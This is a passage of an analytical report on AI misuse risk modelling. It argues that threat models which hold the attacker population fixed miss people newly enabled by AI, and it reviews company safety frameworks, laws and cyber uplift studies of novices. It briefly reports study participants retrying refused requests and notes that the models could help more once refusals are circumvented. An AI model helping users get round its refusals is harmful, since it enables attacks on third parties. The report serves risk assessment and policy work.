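# Threat models that assume a fixed attacker population as capabilities spread

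## What does it mean to assume a fixed population of attackers?

A threat model is a structured account of who could cause harm, by what route, and how likely and how large the harm is. Security teams use threat models to decide which defences to fund. In recent years, researchers, governments and AI developers have also built them for the misuse of AI, such as using an AI model to break into a company's computers or develop a biological weapon. Definitions vary, and *ISADM* (2025), a paper that merges several existing security frameworks, attributes this to differing assumptions about context, objectives and operating environment.

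To assume a fixed population of attackers is to treat their number and kinds as unchanged when a new capability becomes available. An analyst who makes this assumption can still conclude that a tool is dangerous, since the same attackers may do far more damage with it. But the analyst's estimate leaves out people who were not attacking before and would start once the tool became available.

Existing attackers are people or groups who already carry out the kind of attack in question. Would-be attackers are willing to attack but lack the skill, money or contacts. They become newly enabled attackers when a tool supplies what they lacked and they go ahead. The label depends on the kind of attack, so a newly enabled attacker may have a long criminal record. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early and wide-ranging forecast of AI misuse, gives an example from outside AI.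 The Islamic State and other non-state groups had recently begun to attack from the air, which they could do only because cheap hobbyist drones had spread and were easy to load with explosives. The Islamic State was already violent, but a list made ten years earlier of everyone who had bombed from the air would have left it out.

Uplift is the improvement in an attacker's performance that comes from access to a tool. Researchers measure it with uplift studies, which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes as evaluations of "human performance on a task with and without AI assistance". The baseline is the estimated risk without the AI capability, and the marginal risk is the risk that the capability adds.

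Common definitions of marginal risk are broad enough to include new attackers. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the US standards agency, covers any additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) includes cyber threats that AI introduces or amplifies. NIST also lists more people being able to take part in malicious activity as one route to harm, alongside new methods and more capable actors. People tend to exclude new attackers later, when they turn the definition into a calculation.

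### The four-factor product

The standard calculation multiplies four numbers:

*expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success*

In symbols, R = N × a × p × h. Murray and colleagues apply this product to AI-assisted cyberattacks. They separate the number of attackers from the number of attempts each one makes because AI could affect them for different reasons. It may give more people an incentive to attack, and it may let each attacker work faster. An analyst who works only with the total number of attacks cannot distinguish these two effects.

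A new tool can therefore raise the total in two ways. It may help existing attackers do better, which raises a, p or h without changing N, or it may lead new people to start attacking, which raises N. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* drew this distinction in 2018 and traced it to two properties of AI systems. An efficient system completes a task more cheaply than a person could, so more people can afford the attack. A scalable system can repeat the task many times, so people who could already afford the attack can carry it out much more often. The report's example is spear phishing, in which the attacker writes a deceptive message for a specific victim. Doing this well takes skilled labour, because the attacker has to pick the victim, research their contacts and write something plausible. If part of that work is automated, more people can do it, perhaps even people who do not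 speak the victim's language, and those who already did it by hand can do it in bulk.

An invented example shows how much the distinction can matter. Suppose 1,000 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success does $50,000 of harm. That makes 500 successes and $25 million of harm a year. Now suppose a new AI model doubles the success rate.

| Group | Attackers | Attempts each | Success rate | Harm per success | Harm per year |
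|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing attackers, without AI | 1,000 | 10 | 5% | $50,000 | $25 million |
| Existing attackers, with AI | 1,000 | 10 | 10% | $50,000 | $50 million |
| Newcomers, if there are 2,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 5% | $20,000 | $4 million |
| Newcomers, if there are 20,000 | 20,000 | 2 | 5% | $20,000 | $40 million |

An analyst who holds the population fixed puts the marginal risk at $25 million. With 2,000 newcomers the correct figure is $29 million, so the analyst has missed about a seventh of it, an error most people who make such estimates would accept. With 20,000 newcomers the correct figure is $65 million, and the analyst has missed more than 60% of it. The AI model and its effect on existing attackers are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the number of newcomers, which the analyst didn't need for the original estimate.

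In the example, each newcomer does $2,000 of harm a year, while an existing attacker who uses AI does $50,000. It would take 12,500 newcomers to match the $25 million that the existing attackers add. So even twice as many newcomers as original attackers can add little to the increase, but more than 12,500 would account for most of it.

Newcomers need a line of their own in the sum. Had the analyst simply raised N from 1,000 to 3,000 and left the other factors alone, the product would have come to $150 million, when the true total was $54 million, because each newcomer would have counted as a practised attacker with AI. Written out, the calculation with two groups is

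*R = N₁a₁p₁h₁ + N₂a₂p₂h₂*

with existing attackers in the first term and newly enabled ones in the second. The fixed-population assumption amounts to setting N₂ to zero. Whether real newcomers are less harmful on average, as they are here, is an empirical matter.

Even an exact measurement of uplift among existing attackers leaves out the harm done by people whom the tool newly enables to attack. These people did no harm of this kind before the tool arrived, so multiplying their past harm by any uplift factor gives zero.

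The factors also affect one another. If attempts succeed twice as often, attacking becomes more worthwhile, and some people who always had the skill may decide to try. Murray and colleagues acknowledge in their methodology paper that more people could be expected to try as the chance of success rises, but their calculation leaves this link out. Even a tool that only experts can use may therefore enlarge the population of attackers, if it makes attacking more attractive to experts who weren't already doing it.

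### Who crosses the line

The number of attackers a tool adds depends on how many people fall just short of the skill an attack requires. In a simple threshold model, M would-be attackers differ in skill, and an attack requires a skill of at least r. If F(r) is the share of would-be attackers whose skill is below r, then M × (1 − F(r)) of them can carry out the attack. A tool that lowers the requirement from r to r′ adds M × (F(r) − F(r′)) attackers, those whose skill lies between the old requirement and the new one.

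Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100,000 would-be attackers whose skill follows a bell curve, and that a tool lowers the skill an attack requires by half a standard deviation. The effect on the number of capable attackers depends heavily on how much skill the attack required before.

| Requirement, in standard deviations from the average | Able before | Able after | Newly able |
|---|---|---|---|
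| Falls from 3 above to 2.5 above | 135 | 621 | 486 |
| Falls from 1 above to 0.5 above | 15,866 | 30,854 | 14,988 |
| Falls from 2 below to 2.5 below | 97,725 | 99,379 | 1,654 |

The same technical improvement adds about thirty times as many able people in the middle of the curve as in the upper tail. But the able population grows proportionally more in the tail, where it more than quadruples, than in the middle, where it slightly less than doubles. The absolute increase probably matters more for attacks that each do modest harm, but 486 more people able to carry out an attack that could kill thousands might matter more than 14,988 more petty fraudsters.

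The requirement r is that of the easiest available route, whether or not that route involves AI. NIST similarly notes that bad actors may already have tools that serve them better than an AI model would. If a criminal market already sells something that lets a beginner carry out the attack, a model that makes it equally easy adds no new attackers, though it might still help existing ones.

An attack also takes several different skills. NIST notes that harming public safety often requires a chain of tasks, that AI helps with only some of them, and that others may require physical infrastructure or a means of distribution. Someone who can neither write malware nor launder the proceeds gains little from a tool that only writes malware. So a model can improve steadily at one step for years while almost no new attackers appear, until an unrelated service removes the last obstacle and many appear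 at once. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) anticipates the case where AI covers most of the chain. A model could already coach a user through setting up servers, scouting a target and starting to use Metasploit, a widely used package of attack software. The paper expected that AI might soon do all the work and leave the human to name targets and objectives, which would expand the pool of potential attackers.

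Most people who could commit a given crime do not, so the number of attackers depends on more than ability. Lack of money, scruples and fear of arrest also keep people from attacking. A fuller model would add someone to the attacker population only if they have the skill, can pay for what the attack needs, and expect to gain more than they risk. AI can change each of these conditions. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* argues that AI could make people more willing to attack by making them harder to trace and by putting psychological distance between them and their victims. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* gives a reason to expect that attackers will be harder to trace. Investigators draw on habits such as when an attacker works or how they name files, and an AI system that runs the attack around the clock reveals few of its operator's habits.

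In the threshold model, easier methods lower r, while a smaller risk of arrest raises M, the number of people willing to attack. M could also fall, because a company that hosts a model and records its users' requests may deter some would-be attackers who would have bought a tool anonymously.

### The OC1 to OC5 scale

To say how high a requirement is, or who doesn't meet it, analysts need a measure of attacking capacity. Researchers who model AI cyber risk have borrowed one from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND on how AI developers could prevent the theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. The report sorts cyber operations into five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. A follow-up RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), reprints the definitions,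 which describe each level by an equivalent amount of labour, time and money.

| Level | Comparable to | Time | Budget up to | Starting resources | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | None | Many hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers' untargeted attacks |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure | Many individual professional hackers; capable groups' low-priority attacks |
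| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; for insiders, access to the organisation | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4, standard operations by leading institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources | Many leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
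| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades | The few operations that the most capable states put first |

The levels are cumulative, so an OC4 operation can do whatever an OC3 operation can, and RAND presents them as points on a continuum. They grade operations rather than the people who run them. A skilled group that launches attacks at random is running OC1 or OC2 operations, but the same group may reach OC3 when it spends months on a single victim. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses the scale to classify actors, defining an OC3 actor as one who would perform at most OC3 operations.

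That convention is convenient, but it can mislead. Suppose a hobbyist uses an AI model to do in a weekend what would take a professional several weeks. By RAND's definition, the operation is OC2. If the analyst reclassifies the hobbyist, the OC2 population grows by one. If the analyst keeps the hobbyist in OC1, based on what hobbyists could do last year, the threat model limits the hobbyist to OC1 operations.

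The scale also gives almost no figures for how many attackers or operations to expect. Its OC4 definition includes a note that the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 such operations a year, and its OC5 definition refers to a handful of operations. It gives no count for OC1 to OC3, where most newcomers would presumably appear. RAND's experts scored the feasibility of each method of theft at each level as the chance that a single operation would succeed, and RAND warns that the combined chance is higher if many try. An attack with a 1% chance of success, for example, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. RAND didn't need to count attackers to match defences to the strongest one a company hopes to keep out, but estimating harm per year requires that count.

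### Where the assumption hides

People rarely state the assumption that no one new will attack. They make it implicitly through ordinary, mostly sensible choices about data and method, and can do so in at least four places.

The simplest form of the assumption is a headcount taken from past data. Analysts who need a value for N, the number of attackers, look at incident reports, police figures and security companies' estimates, all of which describe people who have already attacked. These sources are right for a baseline, but reusing the same N in the estimate with AI leaves out would-be attackers, who don't appear in incident data until they attack. Good historical records can make this error harder to spot because they make the number look well founded.

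A list of actor types drawn up in advance can have the same effect even when every headcount on it is open to revision. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues calculate that the types of actor, target and attack they consider yield 560 combinations, far too many to model, so they model only a selection. From the cyber models they exclude, among others, attacks on critical infrastructure by OC1 actors as unrealistic, because hobbyists are generally unable to carry them out. That is a fair description of hobbyists without AI. But if AI made such attacks feasible for amateurs, the new attackers would fall under the excluded scenario, and revising N later would not add it back. Murray and colleagues concede that their selection leans towards historically common scenarios, and defend this for a 12-month horizon because novel scenarios are likely to be a small part of the risk over that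 period. This defence is reasonable for one year and a slow-moving technology, but it gets weaker as the horizon lengthens or the models improve faster.

Uplift studies raise a subtler difficulty because their participants are taken to represent attackers in general. Suppose 5 of 100 novices complete a task without AI and 10 of another 100 complete it with AI. A modeller could double p for existing attackers, even though they are not novices. Or the modeller could treat the result as evidence about entry, since about five more of every hundred novices who try can now do the task. The second reading is closer to what the study measured, but using it requires knowing how many such novices exist and what share of them would try. The study provides neither figure, because the researchers recruited the participants and asked them to make the attempt. Even the measured skill may not transfer. NIST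 warns that organisations may be unable to reproduce the time, resources, infrastructure or niche expertise that a real attacker would have.

Lastly, some capability thresholds are defined by how much a model helps one person. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer's framework requires stronger safeguards. If the threshold is significant help to a person with basic training, evaluators can test the model with such people without estimating how many of them would attack. The result is the same whether there are 50 of them or 50,000. This is still true when the wording mentions newcomers. Executive Order 14110, the US order on AI that NIST was carrying out with its draft, included in its definition of a dual-use model one that substantially lowers "the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An evaluator could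 apply that wording without knowing how many non-experts would seek such weapons.

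## Whom do AI risk frameworks count as attackers?

A frontier safety framework is a company's policy on which model abilities call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have each published one. Their biological thresholds usually specify a kind of attacker, while their cyber thresholds mostly describe what the model can do without specifying who would use it. None of the thresholds specifies the number of attackers.

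### Company thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people "with basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it. This version of the policy took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

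The second threshold concerns novel weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19 or more. The attacker is a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. A model crosses this threshold if it lets such a team do work, from design to release, that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists (Anthropic gives "hundreds" as an example). The policy therefore gives a rough figure for the experts whose scarcity has held attackers back, but none for the teams that might want to hire one.

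"Otherwise" here means in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. If evaluators instead compared each model with the one before it, a series of small improvements could enable many new attackers without any single model appearing to do so.

States have become less prominent in these definitions. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons. Its current weapons thresholds do not mention states, though the policy's recommendations for models that automate research cover users backed by top-tier states.

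The policy has no cyber threshold. Anthropic handles cyber misuse mainly by restricting access, as its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes. Its generally available models block most cybersecurity work, and vetted security professionals can apply for one of three levels of wider access. Anthropic therefore treats every unvetted user as a possible attacker and does not have to decide whether the likely attacker is a teenager or a crime syndicate.

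OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a High model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and it requires safeguards during development as well for a Critical one. In the 2025 version, the High biological threshold refers to novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and compares their performance with what they could do using 2021 tools. The Critical biological threshold refers to experts, or to a model that needs no human help.

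The cyber thresholds do not specify who the attacker is. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, announced the first model to reach the Critical cyber level. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find new software flaws and work out how to use them to attack many well-defended systems, without human direction at each stage. Such a model could presumably help a beginner more than an expert, who could already do some of the work. But a model would meet the threshold even if only experts could give it the tools and access it needs.

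OpenAI has since been changing its approach. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company concluded in August that the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which organises safeguards by whether a model is running in research, inside the company or with outside users. A Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports OpenAI's reasoning that when a model is released outside the company, the number and variety of users grow at once, and some of them will deliberately try to make the model do harm. The size of the user base therefore influences which safeguards OpenAI relies on, but this falls short of estimating how many users are attackers, or how many of those are new to attacking.

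The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* named low- to medium-resourced actors in its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One catastrophic scenario in Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) was the spread of known, medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to people of low or moderate skill.

| Framework and area | Attacker named | What the model must do |
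|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known biological and chemical weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | Significantly help them obtain and use a weapon |
| Anthropic, novel biological and chemical weapons | A well-resourced team | Replace a scarce, world-leading specialist |
| OpenAI, High, biological and chemical | Novices with a basic relevant background | Give meaningful help in creating a known threat |
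| OpenAI, Critical, biological and chemical | Experts, or no human at all | Enable a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process alone |
| OpenAI, High, cyber | None | Remove bottlenecks to larger-scale operations |
| OpenAI, Critical, cyber | None | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems |
| Google DeepMind (2025), weapons | Low- to medium-resourced actors | Add expected harm on a severe scale |
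| Google DeepMind (2025), cyber | None | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta (2025), biological and chemical | Low- and moderate-skill actors, for known weapons | Contribute to the spread of those weapons |
| Meta (2025), cyber | None | For example, break into a well-defended company network automatically |

Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to requiring an estimate of the number of attackers. Expected harm depends partly on that number, so calculating it requires at least a rough idea of how many there are. But the threshold does not prescribe a calculation, so an evaluator can still use judgement to decide whether it has been met.

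Meta's list also included widespread economic damage from scams conducted at scale. Many small offenders could together cause that damage, as could a single criminal group running thousands of automated conversations. The scenario was about total damage and did not distinguish between the two.

### Laws and government forecasts

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can voluntarily use to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, goes further than the company thresholds. It lists the potential number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors among the sources of risk that developers should consider. It also distinguishes two ways a model can add to cyber or weapons risk. The model can lower barriers to entry, which would enable new attackers, or increase the impact an attacker can achieve, which would make existing attackers more harmful.

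The code lets developers choose their method. Estimates of probability and severity may be qualitative, so a company could describe the number of malicious actors as large without giving a figure. But a company that follows the code has to consider that number, and a regulator has grounds to ask how it did so.

California's SB 53, a transparency law for developers of the most advanced models, defines catastrophic risk by outcome. The model must materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law's weapons provision refers to "expert-level assistance" without specifying who receives it. Its cyber provision covers attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. That provision would be hard to apply to a newcomer using an AI assistant, because a human is directing the attack.

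New York's RAISE Act took a similar approach. The version the legislature passed in 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and also covered weapons and crimes that a model commits without meaningful human intervention. The governor signed it that December after agreeing on amendments to bring it closer to California's law. Neither state included the number of attackers in its test.

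Companies may use other definitions for their own decisions. OpenAI covers its obligations under California's law and the EU code in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which notes that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic also handles statutory definitions in separate compliance documents. A company could therefore assess the number of malicious actors for a European regulator without addressing it in its own thresholds.

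*The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (2024), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, divides attackers more finely, into three classes: highly capable states; less capable states, companies that sell to states, and organised crime groups; and less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals and hacktivists. For each class, the agency forecast how much AI would help with tasks such as reconnaissance and phishing. It expected the least skilled class to gain most in phishing and other social engineering, though from a low base.

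The agency also expected AI to lower the barrier for novices. In a second forecast, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (2025), it expected AI-enabled intrusion tools to reach a wider range of state and non-state actors. Both forecasts imply that there will be new attackers, but the agency graded how much AI would help each class of attacker without saying how large each class was or how many people would join it. A reader can learn from the forecasts that a typical low-skilled attacker will become more effective, but not whether there will be 5% more such attackers or five times as many.

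### What a novice threshold can and cannot do

A threshold for novices does account for the possibility that AI makes new people capable of an attack. If someone with an undergraduate degree could not previously make a given weapon and now can, the AI model has added to the number of people able to make it. In terms of the threshold model, the evaluator has found that the required skill r has fallen to about the level of a science graduate, but has not measured M, the number of would-be attackers, or how many of them previously lacked the required skill.

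The number of people with the stated background is not enough to estimate the number of attackers, because the share willing to attack varies by field. Millions of people have science degrees, and almost none of them want to commit mass murder. The share willing to commit online fraud is surely larger. The same finding about skill could therefore mean a handful of new attackers in one field and tens of thousands in another.

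A developer could reasonably reply that a threshold only has to trigger safeguards, which doesn't require estimating the number of attackers. Nobody knows how many people secretly want a biological weapon, and a company under commercial pressure might choose a convenient estimate. If one success could kill thousands, a few capable and willing people are enough to justify protection. Anthropic's protections also take effect without such an estimate. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company commits to its existing safeguards at the biological and chemical thresholds whatever its competitors do.

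The reply works for deciding whether to have safeguards, but less well for deciding how strong they should be. If safeguards stop a share s of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, the expected number of successful attacks per year is

*N × a × p × (1 − s)*

where N is the number of attackers, a the attempts each makes in a year, and p the chance that an attempt succeeds without safeguards. Suppose each attacker makes one attempt a year with a 5% chance of success. With 20 attackers, safeguards that stop 99% of successes leave an expected 0.01 a year, or one in a century. With 20,000 attackers, the same safeguards leave 10 a year. To keep the expected number down to 0.1 a year, the developer would need to stop 90% of successes in the first case and 99.99% in the second. The two models could have crossed the same threshold by the same margin.

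Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that individual users and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". This standard could apply to each user separately or to all users together. A very small increase in the chance that any one user causes a catastrophe might be acceptable with a hundred users but not with a hundred million. Applying the standard to all users together seems to fit the policy's purpose better, and it requires at least a rough estimate of how many would-be attackers there are.

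Anthropic's Risk Reports, which the policy requires every three to six months, would be a natural place to estimate how many people might attack. The reports must assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. They must also describe threat models and any other material considerations, but the policy does not specifically require an estimate of the number of attackers. It also uses "marginal risk analysis" in a narrower sense, to mean an argument that the company's own models add relatively little risk, given the risk from other developers' AI. If every developer argued this way, each could call its contribution small even if together they had enabled many newcomers. The requirement to assess absolute risk guards against this if the assessment includes those newcomers.

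The trigger defence is weakest for a capability that gives modest help to very many people. Suppose a million fraudsters each make 50 attempts a year and steal $30,000 per success, and a model raises their success rate from 1% to 1.1%. That adds 50,000 successes and $1.5 billion in losses a year, but only $1,500 per fraudster. An evaluator looking for significant help to an individual would probably not find it. An experiment would need about 163,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level.

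If the slightly better odds also attract 100,000 newcomers who do as well as the others, the newcomers add a further $1.65 billion. That is more than the increase from existing fraudsters doing better, even though the population has grown by only a tenth. None of this would count as a catastrophic risk under California's law, because no single incident comes close to $1 billion.

Catastrophic-risk thresholds are defensible as triggers for rare, extreme harms, and developers could fairly object that they never designed them for ordinary fraud. Anthropic explicitly limits its policy to catastrophes and leaves other harms to its usage rules and other research, and its restrictions on cyber work apply without any threshold. But a model below every threshold could still add a great deal to the total harm from misuse, and "below threshold" does not mean that few new attackers will appear.

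### When newcomers become visible

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) assesses malicious use in three stages: plausibility, or whether a system can do the harmful task at all; performance, or how well it does the task; and observed use, or whether people use it for the task in practice. A summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the framework covers the likelihood of misuse and leaves severity to other research.

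At the plausibility stage, experts try to get the system to perform the task at least once. They may write better prompts, connect software tools or retrain the model on relevant examples. This is a sensible way to avoid missing a dangerous ability, but it shows almost nothing about whether a newcomer could use that ability. Goldstein and Sastry observe that the best techniques for drawing out a model's abilities require extensive experience with AI systems. A specialist may therefore succeed where a beginner would give up.

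The performance stage can show who is able to use a model to cause harm. It includes experiments that test novices. In one of Goldstein and Sastry's examples, researchers might give an undergraduate a language model and access to a laboratory, then see whether the student can make a biological agent. The stage also includes comparisons with other tools, because attackers have little reason to use a model that merely repeats what a search engine offers. Goldstein and Sastry criticise a 2023 exercise in which MIT students got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens, because the researchers did not test whether the chatbot did better than Google.

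Whether a performance test can detect that a model enables new attackers depends largely on what the model is compared with. For cyberattacks, Goldstein and Sastry suggest comparing it with specialised software, with one person using that software, or with a large team of people and machines. A model might add nothing to the work of an expert team and still let a beginner do something that only such a team could do before. Comparing the model with the team would miss this uplift, so the relevant comparison is with the beginner working alone.

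Even a well-chosen test can identify only potential new attackers, because researchers cannot ethically give real attackers a new tool to see what they do with it. Performance results can narrow down who might start attacking, and cost estimates can suggest whether it would be worthwhile for them. Researchers cannot see whether they actually start until the third stage.

Goldstein and Sastry first ask systematically who the attackers are when they turn to observed use. They propose looking at the application, the actor and the frequency. Researchers might expect terrorists to use a model to design chemical weapons, for instance, but find that the user is a state with little knowledge of chemistry. One person who asks once also presents a different risk from dozens of groups that ask routinely. They recall that US government analysts in the 1980s worried that published encryption code would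 help the Soviet Union break into American networks. The threat turned out to be criminals, who used encryption to hide their activities.

AI companies have some of the best evidence about who misuses a model after its release. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to look for users involved in cyber or biological misuse, and can combine information from several accounts. Researchers can supplement such monitoring with criminal forums, leaked messages and incident databases. These sources are especially important for models that people run on their own computers, where the developer can't see how they are used.

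But someone who misuses a model may already have been an attacker. To call a person newly enabled, an investigator has to establish that they had not carried out this kind of attack before and could not feasibly have done so without the tool. An account's history might help with the first point, though an experienced criminal can open a new account. A log of requests can't settle the second, because it doesn't show what would have happened without the tool. Goldstein and Sastry add that investigators can sometimes trace an attack to an internet address without learning who was at the computer.

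Undetected attackers may also differ from detected ones. Beginners might be overrepresented in known cases because their mistakes make them easier to catch, or underrepresented because they steal amounts too small for victims to report. Goldstein and Sastry warn that collecting more public cases may even worsen the bias if the hidden cases differ from the public ones.

Another difficulty is that companies test models against their thresholds before release, but most evidence of how people use the models comes afterwards. Evidence from an earlier model can inform the next decision, but Goldstein and Sastry warn that people who ignored one generation of tools may take up the next. They suggest structured forecasting by experts as a partial remedy, though they acknowledge its mixed record on AI. A developer could ask forecasters whether a model will be misused and how many people will attack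 for the first time because of it, then compare their answers with the accounts it later finds misusing the model.

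## What do uplift studies show about people who are not yet attackers?

Uplift studies that recruit beginners can show whether an AI model enables people to carry out an attack they could not carry out before, but not how many of those people would ever attack anyone.

In cyber trials, novices using models from 2024 and 2025 made modest gains, most of which could not be distinguished from chance. Agents available in 2026 completed the tasks from one of these trials with almost no human help.

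### Novices with chatbots

In an early test of this kind, Meta studied whether its Llama 3 405B model would enable more people to carry out attacks and whether it would make practised attackers better (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024, *CYBERSECEVAL 3*). The participants were 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half with other technical backgrounds. Each spent an hour on a capture-the-flag challenge, in which players break into a computer set up for the purpose. They could use search engines but no AI. Each then spent an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty with the model.

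The novices completed 22% more phases of the attack with the model and took about nine minutes less per phase. The experts completed 6% fewer phases. Neither difference was statistically significant, and no novice finished a whole challenge with or without the model.

Every participant used the model in the second hour, so some of the novices' gain may have come from an hour's practice. Wan and colleagues also mention problems that could have hidden a gain. The second hour may have overlapped with participants' scheduled meetings, and some participants hesitated to interrupt the model's long answers. The "novices" were also technical staff at a large software company, who probably start much closer to the skill an attack requires than most would-be attackers do.

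RAND used a better design in a trial for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants. RAND randomly assigned half to use AI and half to work without it, which removes the practice problem. The AI group used leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The challenges covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. They included three attack chains, each a sequence of steps that make up a complete operation.

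The researchers compared novices with technical participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. The completion results were generally not statistically significant in either group, and Aguirre and colleagues say there is limited evidence that novices gained more.

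A trial of this size would probably miss even a large effect. If 20% of novices finished a chain without AI and 38% finished it with AI, a simple comparison would need about 100 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the 18-point rise. RAND had about 78 people in each group, counting both tiers. The lack of significance is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference, but it is also a reason not to treat 18 points as a measured quantity.

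Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though these differences were not significant either. The ratios are also hard to interpret because they cover only people who finished. If AI helped some weaker novices finish who otherwise would not have, those novices were probably slow and would raise the AI group's average time. The speedup for novices who would have finished anyway could then be larger than 2.2 times.

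Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those, or about one in five of everyone with AI, needed three or more follow-up attempts. So the trial measured how much models with working safeguards helped novices, which is the right quantity for predicting what happens when a company releases a guarded model. It probably understates how much the same models could help someone who had found a way around the refusals.

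A smaller study found clearer gains by measuring partial progress. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight tasks that a low-skilled, opportunistic attacker might realistically try. They had code written by mid-2025 AI models for some attempts and only the internet for the rest. With the code, participants got 0.88 of a step further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71) and completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks. When the researchers instead combined the results task by task, a participant with the code had a 59% chance of outperforming one without it. The interval ran from 46% to 72%, which includes the 50% that would mean no difference, so this second result could be due to chance.

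Among people who worked under both conditions, those below the 60th percentile closed 47% of the gap to the top performers. That fits RAND's data, where AI seemed to help the weakest most. But some of the gain may be regression to the mean. If Che and colleagues ranked participants by their results without the code, the bottom of the ranking would include people who had had a bad day, and they would tend to improve on a second attempt whatever tools they had.

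### Why early help matters for entry

In RAND's study, uplift among novices was strongest on the first questions of each attack chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave participants some mixture of basic skills and motivation to carry on, rather than an equal boost at every step.

A completion rate can hide an effect like this. Suppose an attack requires five steps. Without AI, 30% of novices get past the first step, and with AI 60% do. Half of those who reach each later step get past it, whether or not they have AI. Out of 1,000 novices, AI raises the number who get past the first step from 300 to 600, but it raises the number who finish only from about 19 to about 38. That difference would be too small to detect in an experiment with 80 people per group.

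The 300 extra starters matter more outside the experiment, where nobody stops them after eight hours. Suppose everyone who gets past the first step keeps practising until they can pass each later step 80% of the time. Then about 123 of the 1,000 would finish without AI and 246 with it, so the same help with the first step adds 123 people able to complete the attack instead of 19. In the threshold model from earlier in the report, a tool adds attackers by lowering the required skill r. Onboarding leaves r unchanged, but more people reach it.

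Either of two other factors could explain RAND's pattern of strong early uplift without any change in motivation. Few participants got far into the harder chains, so any benefit from AI on the later questions would have been hard to detect. Early questions may also be easier for a chatbot to answer.

It is also uncertain how long the motivation would last. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. After about ten minutes with an AI assistant, people who lost access to it did worse than people who had never had it, and gave up more often. These tasks are very different from hacking, and the researchers measured persistence after taking the AI away, whereas RAND's participants kept theirs. The two results are compatible, because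 a beginner might persist for as long as the assistant keeps answering and quit soon after a company closes the account. If so, cutting off access would work better against newcomers than against experienced attackers, who have their own skills.

### Agents that need little help

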